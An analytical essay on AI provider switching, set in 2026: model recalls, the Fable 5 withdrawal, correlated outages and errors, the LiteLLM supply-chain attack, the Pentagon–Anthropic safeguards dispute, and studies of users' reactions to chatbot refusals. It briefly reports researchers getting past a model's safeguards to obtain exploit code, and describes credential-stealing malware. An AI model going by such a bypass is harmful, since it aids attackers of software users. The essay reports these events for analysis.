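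Such warnings already work in some cases. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its platform, which led Anthropic to an account producing political posts in Kenya in batches of 50. The posts praised the energy minister for stopping an electricity price increase and were meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic removed the account and built detectors based on the operation's behaviour. These can recognise the same methods in a new account, so they depend less on a long account history. For now, providers largely decide for themselves when to share a warning, but rules could change that.

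A warning is useful only if someone can act on it. Anthropic also banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for design and programming, but the platform kept running on local models, which no provider could switch off.

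## The case for always having a second provider

A hospital or power company that relies on AI could lose its provider to an outage, a contract dispute, a bankruptcy or a government order. A model from another provider would let it keep operating, and it would want to be as hard to cut off as the surveillance platform in Mali. The Pentagon, for example, relied on a single model and came to regret it.

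Backups may also make it easier to recall a dangerous model. Suppose a flaw in a model would cause $1 billion of damage if criminals exploited it, and withdrawing the model until engineers fix the flaw would cost customers $200 million. Withdrawal is worthwhile only if the chance of exploitation is above 20%. If customers have another model ready and lose only $20 million, withdrawal is worthwhile above 2%. A regulator can then act on weaker evidence, which matters because early evidence of a new danger is usually weak.

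Keeping services running and making recalls easy can conflict. An open-weight model on the customer's own computers is the backup that best protects a service, because nobody can take it away, but that also prevents a recall if the model proves dangerous.

Easy switching also makes a voluntary recall riskier for the provider, since customers who leave during the recall may stay with a rival. A regulator doesn't bear that loss. The argument is therefore stronger for recalls that a government orders than for voluntary ones.

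### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, June 12. It was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it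 cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its other models available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

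Customers had no warning. The developer theahura (2026), in *Tech Things*, describes an agent that stopped partway through work on a game because the model no longer existed. The developer suspected a login problem, a usage limit and then a fault in the team's own software before hearing the news from a friend. The Next Web reported that developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older Opus models, a significant downgrade for coding. A writer at the technology site ServeTheHome had a project stop altogether because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it.

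These are a few people's accounts, and they don't show how many customers moved to a rival. Interest in open-weight backups grew, especially in GLM-5.2, but according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, it would be "wildly overstating it" to say everyone had switched. Going back to an older model can take minutes if the application already worked with it, but moving a production system to an unfamiliar model often takes weeks. Many customers without a tested backup therefore could not have finished switching before Fable 5 returned.

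The withdrawal of Fable 5 was an easy test of companies' backup plans. The model had been available for three days, so few companies can have built anything important on it, and the models they had used the week before still worked. Many customers therefore had an older Anthropic model as their backup, which would have been useless if Anthropic itself had failed.

The organisations using Mythos 5 were in a harder position because, by Anthropic's account, no other model is as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Even those whose access the government restored first waited two weeks.

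### What June suggests about future recalls

Within hours, a provider can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but this reduces danger only if the model is more dangerous than what people use instead. In Anthropic's tests of other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report, and every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is right, the withdrawal did little to hinder an attacker who knew of Amazon's technique.

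Cheaper recalls will also tend to be more frequent, and more of them will be mistaken. In the example above, a regulator that acts on a 2% chance of exploitation will withdraw a model over a flaw that criminals would have left alone 98% of the time. That can still be good policy if customers lose only $20 million, but it is bad policy if the regulator underestimates how much they depend on the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision arbitrary and noted that withdrawing a model after release disrupts customers everywhere. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to all providers would essentially halt new releases.

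A second American provider offers a customer only limited protection against action by the US government. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, DW reported. Its framework for advanced models is meant to be voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* considers it voluntary in name only. The government had still not published the framework by mid-October, leaving it unclear which models it covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Customers therefore can't easily judge which models might become unavailable at the same time. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, American developers' flagship products can be suspended with little notice.

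Unpredictable recalls give customers, particularly foreign ones, a reason to choose models that Washington cannot recall. A bank in Frankfurt that feared another recall like the one in June could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. The bank would be better protected, but a later recall of a dangerous model would reach fewer of its users. Clear rules and advance notice could weaken this incentive by making it less risky to rely on a model that can be recalled.

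Providers may worry that customers who leave won't return. An August news article reposted to the Link mailing list, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, reported that businesses were spending more on Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5, launched in late July, than on Fable 5. Price probably explains this better than the withdrawal does, and the money still went to Anthropic.

The consultancy Gartner advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to a weaker model. It recommended choosing a replacement for each kind of work according to the risk, and pausing work that could not tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters, for example, can have staff write them for a few days, which may be safer than using a model it has barely tested.

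### When several providers fail on the same day

Suppose a provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If a customer has a second provider that is equally reliable and fails independently, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause that takes out both, they will be down at once for about four and a half hours a year, roughly 20 times as long. The second provider still removes about 90% of the downtime, but nearly all that remains comes from the shared cause.

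ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same US morning, September 3, 2026. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, which draws on the companies' status pages, reports the first errors at about 13:23 UTC for several Claude models and 13:30 for Grok. Grok was down for three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), the status log of Duke University's IT office, records problems with OpenAI's services and then with Claude. Claude was back by 12:34 pm local time, and OpenAI's services seemed to be working again half an hour later.

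OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed infrastructure issues, and neither identified a common cause. CircleID found nothing in the status information that established a shared cloud or network failure. But the explanations are too brief to rule out a connection, since either problem could have had an outside cause.

It is hard to judge whether the September failures coincided by chance without knowing how often each service fails. If each of the three had one three-hour outage a month at a random time, all three would overlap about once in 1,600 years. If each had one a week, always during the same 40 working hours, all three would overlap roughly once a year. Outages probably do cluster in working hours, when use is heaviest and engineers are making changes. The September failures therefore suggest a shared weakness but fall well short of proving one.

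Customers with a different backup could keep working. Google's Gemini models and Claude Haiku seemed unaffected early in the outage, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down* (2026). Some Gemini users reported slow or failed responses, although Google had not confirmed a widespread problem. An organisation that always needs a model can reduce its exposure to outages by choosing providers that use different clouds, or by keeping a small open-weight model on its own machines for the most urgent tasks.

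### Whether rivals have room for everyone

The Gemini complaints may have arisen because people turned to it when the other services failed, though nothing published confirms this. A backup that works for one customer can still fail when thousands need it at once.

Suppose three equal providers each use 80% of their computing capacity. If one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, demand on each of those rises to 120% of its capacity, so a sixth of all requests go unanswered. To absorb the loss, each provider would normally have to keep a third of its capacity idle. The problem is worse when a large provider fails. If one provider serves half the market and two others serve a quarter each, all at 80% of capacity, losing the largest leaves 37.5% of requests unanswered.

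Providers seem unlikely to have that much spare capacity in 2026, given the shortage that led OpenAI to turn away new ChatGPT Pro subscribers. Idle chips are expensive, and no single provider earns much by keeping them ready in case a rival fails. Providers could free some computers by slowing their responses, offering smaller models or interrupting training, which might be enough for an outage of a few hours. Absorbing a large provider's customers for months would be much harder.

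The June withdrawal did not test this. Anthropic could run its older models on the computers that had been running Fable 5, so it could serve many of the displaced customers itself. But if a provider goes bankrupt or loses its data centres, its computing capacity may disappear along with its models.

Usage limits are another obstacle, because providers commonly cap how much each account can use, and an account opened for emergencies may have a low cap. A company that wants a dependable backup has to arrange enough capacity in advance and may have to pay for it all year. Sending a small share of its ordinary work to the backup also helps, because staff then learn about expired keys and broken prompts before an emergency. But reserving capacity protects one customer only by putting it ahead of others, so if every customer did this, someone would have to build the extra capacity.

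### Models that make the same mistakes

A working backup model can still be a poor replacement if it shares the fault that made the customer leave. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues studied shared mistakes among more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question on one leaderboard incorrectly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

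Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A customer choosing a backup will naturally want another leading model, which may make many of the same errors as the first.

Suppose a company uses a second provider's model to check the first one's answers and sends any disagreement to a person. Out of 10,000 answers, the first model gets 1,000 wrong, and the second also gets 400 of those wrong. If the models give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 400, 240 errors pass the check and the other 760 go to a person. If their wrong answers were random, they would match a third of the time, and only about 133 errors would pass.

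*Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later found that different companies' models often give strikingly similar responses even to open-ended requests with many good answers. Similar responses are not necessarily errors, and neither paper measured whether models share dangerous faults, such as a weakness to the same jailbreak. But models this similar could plausibly share those faults too. A company that leaves a model because of a particular failure should therefore test the replacement for that failure, since changing provider is weak evidence that the problem has gone.

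### When the gateway is the weak point

Many companies reach their second provider through a gateway, which can also fail. If both providers are down at the same time for four and a half hours a year and the gateway is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the gateway adds almost nine hours. The total of about 13 hours is still far less than the 44 hours of downtime with one provider, but the gateway causes most of it. Attackers who take over the gateway can do more damage than an outage would.

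LiteLLM is a free, open-source gateway. It has over 95 million downloads a month, according to Mozilla.ai's article *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that companies use it partly to manage access keys and costs in one place. One installation can therefore hold the keys to every provider a company uses.

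On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Attackers had already tampered with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system used. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains that the build system fetched Trivy without specifying a trusted version and ran it where it could read LiteLLM's publishing passwords. The attackers used those passwords to upload their releases directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so checking it alone would not have revealed the attack.

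Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the malware to PyPI, dates version 1.82.8 to 10:52. That version included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even if the user never opens LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, including environment variables, where developers often keep their AI providers' keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

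People received the malware if they installed or updated LiteLLM that day without pinning it (telling the installer to fetch one exact version). Some had never chosen LiteLLM, because another program they installed, such as an agent framework, fetched it for them. The malware did not reach customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or users of its official packaged gateway, which pins the software it depends on.

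PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for two hours and 32 minutes, from upload to quarantine, while LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI carried out the quarantine, and the first complaint came an hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when LiteLLM's 40 minutes would already have passed. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed an unpinned copy before 16:00 UTC to check for the malware.

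PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time were unpinned. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, since automated systems often install the same software many times a day.

The damage is only partly known. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The SANS Internet Storm Center reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code, video interviews and identity documents. TechInformed reported that Mercor had not confirmed any theft. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and unconfirmed reports suggested that the breach had exposed information about their projects. A company that buys from all three to spread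 its risk may still depend on suppliers that the three share.

Attackers kept targeting LiteLLM that spring. In late April, they began exploiting a flaw in how it checks access keys, days after the flaw became public. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the flaw let them read and potentially change the gateway's database. Help Net Security reports that attackers later exploited another flaw that could let them run their own commands.

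LiteLLM has since separated the stages of its build system and begun signing its packaged releases so that users can check where they came from. PyPI recommends pinning and waiting a few days before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have kept out the March malware, which PyPI quarantined within three hours. But the same wait could have delayed the fix for the April flaw while attackers were already exploiting that flaw, so PyPI advises companies to exempt security updates from the wait.

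A company can also limit what a thief gains from its gateway by capping the spending on each key and storing the backup provider's key elsewhere. Engineers would then have to connect to the backup by hand in an emergency, which might take an hour instead of a second. A hospital's letter-writing tool can wait that long, but a service that must respond immediately may need both keys in the gateway and much stronger protection for it.

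## Do customers leave over unsafe conduct or over safeguards?

In the last days of February 2026, two groups of customers reacted in opposite ways to the same safeguards. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic and turned to its rivals. When OpenAI agreed to take Anthropic's place, many people deleted ChatGPT in protest and downloaded Claude.

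These events are unusual because customers seldom know enough about a provider's safeguards to react to them. They are imperfect evidence of how customers react, because the Pentagon had powers that no ordinary customer has and the protesters were angry about more than safeguards. Studies of how people react when a chatbot refuses a request avoid both problems but have other limitations.

### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

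American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow any lawful use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

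Some of Anthropic's reasons concerned harm to the buyer. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and the company believed that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also raised a concern about harm to others, arguing that legislators did not foresee what AI makes possible in surveillance when they wrote existing law.

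The two limits were promises in a contract, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. It also could not see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon's version of the model included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. But a model can still refuse a request because of how its maker trained it, and this possibility alarmed officials.

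Pentagon officials became more worried in January, after US forces used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Officials said Anthropic had asked Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the model had played a part. Anthropic said it had discussed only routine technical matters. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, asking what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight". Michael took the question to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the department's leaders realised that they depended on one provider and had no alternative.

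In February a senior official told Axios that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic was unworkable. But the official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government work. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* also reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary guardrails for the Pentagon. The official claimed that one of the three had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard.

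Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military. Or he might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused.

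### More than six months to replace Claude

On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company and gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider. The Pentagon confirmed the supply-chain designation the following week, a step that Fortune (2026) called unprecedented.

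OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the ban, and xAI soon joined it. Installing their models took much longer. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the Pentagon would need more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude to help identify targets. On May 1 the Pentagon signed classified-network agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The Pentagon would use their technology for "lawful operational use", Martin reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026).

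The six months ended in late August with the work unfinished. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that Palantir's Maven, a system that helps the military choose targets, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, 2026).

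Both men had reasons to present the change as a success. Michael had led the negotiations that broke down, and Sankar's company sells Maven to the military. Michael also did not say what the 90% measured. If he was counting applications, the remaining tenth could include some of the hardest to move. Still, the two accounts are consistent, and a customer with great resources missed its own urgent deadline by at least two weeks. Most companies in VentureBeat's survey replaced a model in a month or less, but few had to install the new one on secret networks during a war.

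How well the new models work is harder to establish. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. One official who still paid for Claude at home told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with it would take four hours on government systems. But the official blamed those systems' lack of features such as agents and email access, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

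### What lock-in did for Anthropic

Anthropic could keep refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use partly because the Pentagon had no ready substitute. Negotiations continued for months after the demand. Even after the ban, the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract and told Anthropic that "we are very close here". A customer that could switch models quickly would have had little reason to keep negotiating.

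Despite the high switching cost, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, before it had lost the contract, probably to keep the customer. This fits the earlier prediction that a provider may loosen safeguards when it expects to lose business. But Anthropic treated two restrictions as matters of principle and accepted the loss of the contract, which shows a limit to the prediction.

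The Pentagon's dependence on Claude also gave it a strong reason to find other suppliers. Michael later said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the provider might have fallen behind its competitors. He wanted several companies, all on "the same exact terms". Having several suppliers is sensible for a military that cannot stop work when one fails, but it leaves each supplier with less power to insist on a limit. If OpenAI asked for a new restriction, the department could move work to Google's or SpaceX's models without starting from scratch.

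Easier switching might have made the dispute less hostile, because a department with a tested alternative would have had less need to consider compelling Anthropic to supply Claude. The department could also have rejected the two limits sooner. Lock-in therefore protected those limits only temporarily, and the protection depended on the provider wanting to use its position to benefit outsiders. A less scrupulous provider could have used the same position to raise its price.

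### Why the Pentagon left, according to two courts

A customer that dislikes a contract can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon did this, but it also tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Only the first action resembles what happens in a market. Capital Brief reported that defence technology companies dropped Claude after the designation. This shows that they feared losing military work, but it doesn't show whether they objected to Anthropic's limits.

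Anthropic challenged the government's actions in two courts, which reached different conclusions about the government's motives. On August 27, the federal district court in northern California ruled that the sweeping measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust a company that had become hostile in the press. The court doubted that officials had ever feared sabotage, because they had also threatened to compel Anthropic's services and were still discussing work on its Mythos model. But it accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor.

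On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under a separate law. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that two of the three judges rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to designate a company that would not allow its products to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Judge Gregory Katsas saw a danger to the military in the safeguards themselves, because overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

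The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reported that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

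It matters for AI safety whether the Pentagon would have kept a quieter supplier with the same limits, and there is some reason to think it would have. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that the department accepted red lines similar to Anthropic's in its deal with OpenAI, hours after the ban. But Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the demand for unrestricted use and added protections against surveillance only after a backlash. If that account is right, OpenAI won the contract without the limits.

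The timing also suggests that the limits mattered in their own right. On January 9, seven weeks before the break, Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. The refusal to renew on Anthropic's terms therefore looks like a decision about who controls how a model is used, and it would probably have affected any provider that insisted on a veto. The attempt to cut Anthropic off from other customers looks more like punishment. Only the refusal to renew is good evidence that a customer will leave over a safeguard, and it comes from a single customer whose work is in exactly the area the safeguard covered.

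### A weekend of uninstalls

The public reaction began while the Pentagon story was unfolding. On Saturday, February 28, Claude became the most downloaded app in the US. An Instagram account called quitGPT gained about 10,000 followers, and a Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes. Some people leaving ChatGPT also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump. The boycott was partly a protest against the administration, and nobody knows how large it would have been if a less divisive government had signed the contract.

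The app-analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% that Saturday compared with Friday (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). The table shows day-to-day changes in other American figures.

| Measure | Friday, February 27 | Saturday, February 28 | Sunday, March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
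| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |

The 295% day-over-day rise in Americans deleting ChatGPT shows that deletions jumped and roughly when, but not how many people were involved, because Sensor Tower did not publish the starting number. The rise would mean 29,500 extra deletions if 10,000 Americans normally deleted the app in a day, or 295,000 if 100,000 did. Even an exact count wouldn't show how many of those people had been paying customers or came back a week later.

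The baseline can also mislead. Sensor Tower compared the jump with an average daily rise in uninstalls of 9% over the previous month. If uninstalls had grown by 9% every day, they would have multiplied thirteenfold in 30 days. Averaging daily changes exaggerates growth when a number goes up and down. For example, if uninstalls rise by 50% and then fall by a third, they are back where they started, but the average change is about 8%. It is more reliable to compare the number of uninstalls, which from February 28 to March 3 averaged roughly three times their level in the preceding 30 days. People were clearly leaving in unusual numbers for at least four days.

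ChatGPT's daily users fell by about 17% between Friday and Sunday, but much of that drop was probably because fewer people use chatbots for work at the weekend. Daily users were only 2% lower than the week before. Claude's users rose by about 27% over the same three days, which is harder to explain by ordinary habits.

Even that increase required few people to leave ChatGPT. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If the ratio was similar in the US, fewer than one in 200 ChatGPT users could have accounted for all of Claude's growth, and they could have kept both apps. A protest can therefore greatly increase a small rival's audience while barely changing the larger company's total.

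### What the boycott achieved and how long it lasted

OpenAI added protections against domestic surveillance to its Pentagon contract after the backlash. This is the clearest sign in these events that customers' displeasure can strengthen a safeguard for other people. OpenAI acted before anyone could know whether the customers who left would stay away, so the threat of lasting losses may have mattered more than the money already lost. Angry reviews probably added to the pressure. ChatGPT received more than 5,000 one-star reviews on March 2 alone. People can write those without giving up the app, so customers were using what Hirschman calls voice as well as exit.

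Besides the objections from customers, Scientific American describes a backlash inside OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics there, announced her resignation on March 7, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. The possibility that its employees would leave may have worried OpenAI more than the loss of some app users, but the published evidence is not enough to separate the effects of the two pressures.

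The Sensor Tower figures end on March 3, so they cannot show whether users came back. OpenAI's total audience recovered from any loss. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, compared with more than 800 million for ChatGPT the previous October. This growth shows that the boycott did not do lasting damage to OpenAI's size, but many boycotters may still have left for good. A million of them would be less than a tenth of a percent of the September total, too few to make a visible difference.

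Business spending followed a similar course. In Ramp's data, the share of American businesses paying OpenAI dipped between January and April but had more than recovered by October. The dip overlapped with the boycott, but Anthropic was already gaining business customers because of new products. Companies buying a coding assistant also had reasons to switch that were unrelated to the Pentagon.

A boycott of this kind is useful mainly against conduct that becomes a public story. Newspapers reported Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's contract within hours of each other, so customers could see a simple contrast between the two companies and switch for free. The protesters also gave up little by moving to a provider that forbids use in autonomous weapons, because few people with a chat app want to run one. They would give up more if the provider refused their own requests.

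### What users do when a model refuses

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, shows directly how people rate refusals. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Pasch (2025) analysed about 50,000 of these votes. According to Kireyev's (2026) summary in *RAW*, a model's chance of winning fell from 36% to 8% when it refused on ethical grounds. The 36% figure is below 50% presumably because voters can also declare a tie.

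The penalty is large, but it is larger here than it would be in most purchases, because a voter sees the refusal next to another model's attempt at the same request and loses nothing by preferring the attempt. The voter also doesn't experience any harm the answer may cause. Pasch didn't adjust for differences between the requests models refuse and those they answer, so the refusal itself may not explain the whole gap. A company that tests models for weeks before choosing one will also consider many other things. Yet training models on such votes will still teach them to refuse less, and ranking models by the votes will reward those that do, much as the simulated audiences in El and Zou's experiment rewarded persuasive messages.

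The wording of a refusal also matters. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) asked people to use a chatbot and rate its replies. Flat refusals drew the worst reactions, and partial compliance, where a model gives some general help but leaves out the dangerous part, drew the mildest. The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's intention accounted for almost none. Users seem to judge a reply mainly by how the model treats them, even when their request is harmful. Providers can therefore reduce annoyance without answering everything, as long as the partial answer leaves out what an attacker needs.

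Kireyev studied users' behavior rather than opinions such as votes and ratings, using logs of real conversations with 15 models. The same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, partly because it chooses its words at random. Kireyev compared refused and answered conversations that began with similar requests, checking whether the user sent another message after the first reply. The difference in how often users continued estimates how many left the conversation because of the refusal.

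Some models appeared in more than one set of logs, which gave 19 combinations of model and data. Thirteen had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal made the user less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest effect (17.4 points) for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4.1 mini, the estimate was 0.2 points, with a small margin of error. In one case, refusals seemed to make users more likely to continue, probably because persistent users kept retrying the same request, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

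The range is so wide that a company cannot assume its users will behave like those in the study. Suppose an application has a million conversations a month and its model refuses 1% of them. With a loss of 17 points, 1,700 more people stop after the first reply. With a loss of 3 points, 300 more do. Either number could matter a lot to an app built around risky conversations but very little to an accounting assistant.

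Stopping a conversation also doesn't mean that a user has changed provider. The user may have accepted the refusal, asked a colleague or taken a break. Some may have intended harm and given up, which is what the safeguard was for. Others may have taken the request to another model, which would hurt the provider without protecting the potential victim. Kireyev measures none of these outcomes, and the method cannot track whether someone cancels an account months later.

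The method costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations for labelling, so a deployer can cheaply learn how many users its model's refusals discourage. Nobody can measure as cheaply how many crimes those refusals prevent. A manager comparing models will therefore have a number for the users a safeguard discourages and at best a guess about its benefit to strangers. A deployer that rents a model through an API also usually can't adjust how often the model refuses. Switching models may be the only way to reduce refusals, and easy switching makes that option more attractive.

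### Unsafe conduct that customers overlooked

If customers reliably punished harm to others, Grok should have struggled in 2026. In January, people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children and spread them on X, which belongs to the same company. The victims weren't xAI customers, so the harm to them could affect its sales only if customers cared about it.

The Pentagon did not treat the scandal as disqualifying. It brought xAI onto its classified networks within weeks of the break with Anthropic. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it also made Grok available to military staff on its general AI portal at the end of August. In September Michael praised Grok's speed. Ramp's October data show SpaceXAI gaining among American businesses too. Grok might have grown faster without the scandal, and none of this shows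 how many people stopped using it in January. But nine months later, the company was winning the kind of customers that a lasting reputation for carelessness should have driven away.

The Pentagon accepted Grok, but it had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top-secret work. Claude also had to pass the government's strictest cloud-security checks for unclassified information. The Pentagon therefore cared a great deal about safety when a failure could expose its own secrets, but it objected when a safeguard limited what it could do to other people.

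Commercial buyers appear to make a similar distinction, though there is less evidence for this. Verint's selection criteria, for instance, protected the company and its customers but not third parties. VentureBeat's survey cannot show how buyers ranked safety against price or performance.

Customers have most dependably rewarded providers for protecting them from harm. They have also rewarded providers for publicly refusing to harm others, at least for a few days, when the refusal was well publicised and did not inconvenience customers. They have mostly kept buying from providers whose models harmed other people, and they have penalised refusals and restrictions that got in their own way. The same person can do all of this. For example, someone who installed Claude in March because Anthropic had stood up to the Pentagon might well have voted against Claude on Chatbot Arena the next day for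 declining to answer a question.

A provider can survive the loss of a customer that objects to its safeguards. Anthropic says that the supply-chain designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than the Pentagon contract was worth. Even so, the share of American businesses paying Anthropic more than doubled between January and October. Almost none of those businesses wanted to conduct mass surveillance or run autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limits on those two uses did not affect them. A filter that regularly interrupts their engineers' work would give them much more reason to leave.

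## Can buyers tell which model is safer?

Buyers can easily compare how capable two models are. Narayanan and Kapur point out that hundreds of benchmarks exist and the leading models all score near the top, so customers can see that these models perform alike. Safety is much harder to compare. The case for easy switching depends on users being able to evaluate models, and a customer who can't tell which provider is more careful may switch to the less careful one.

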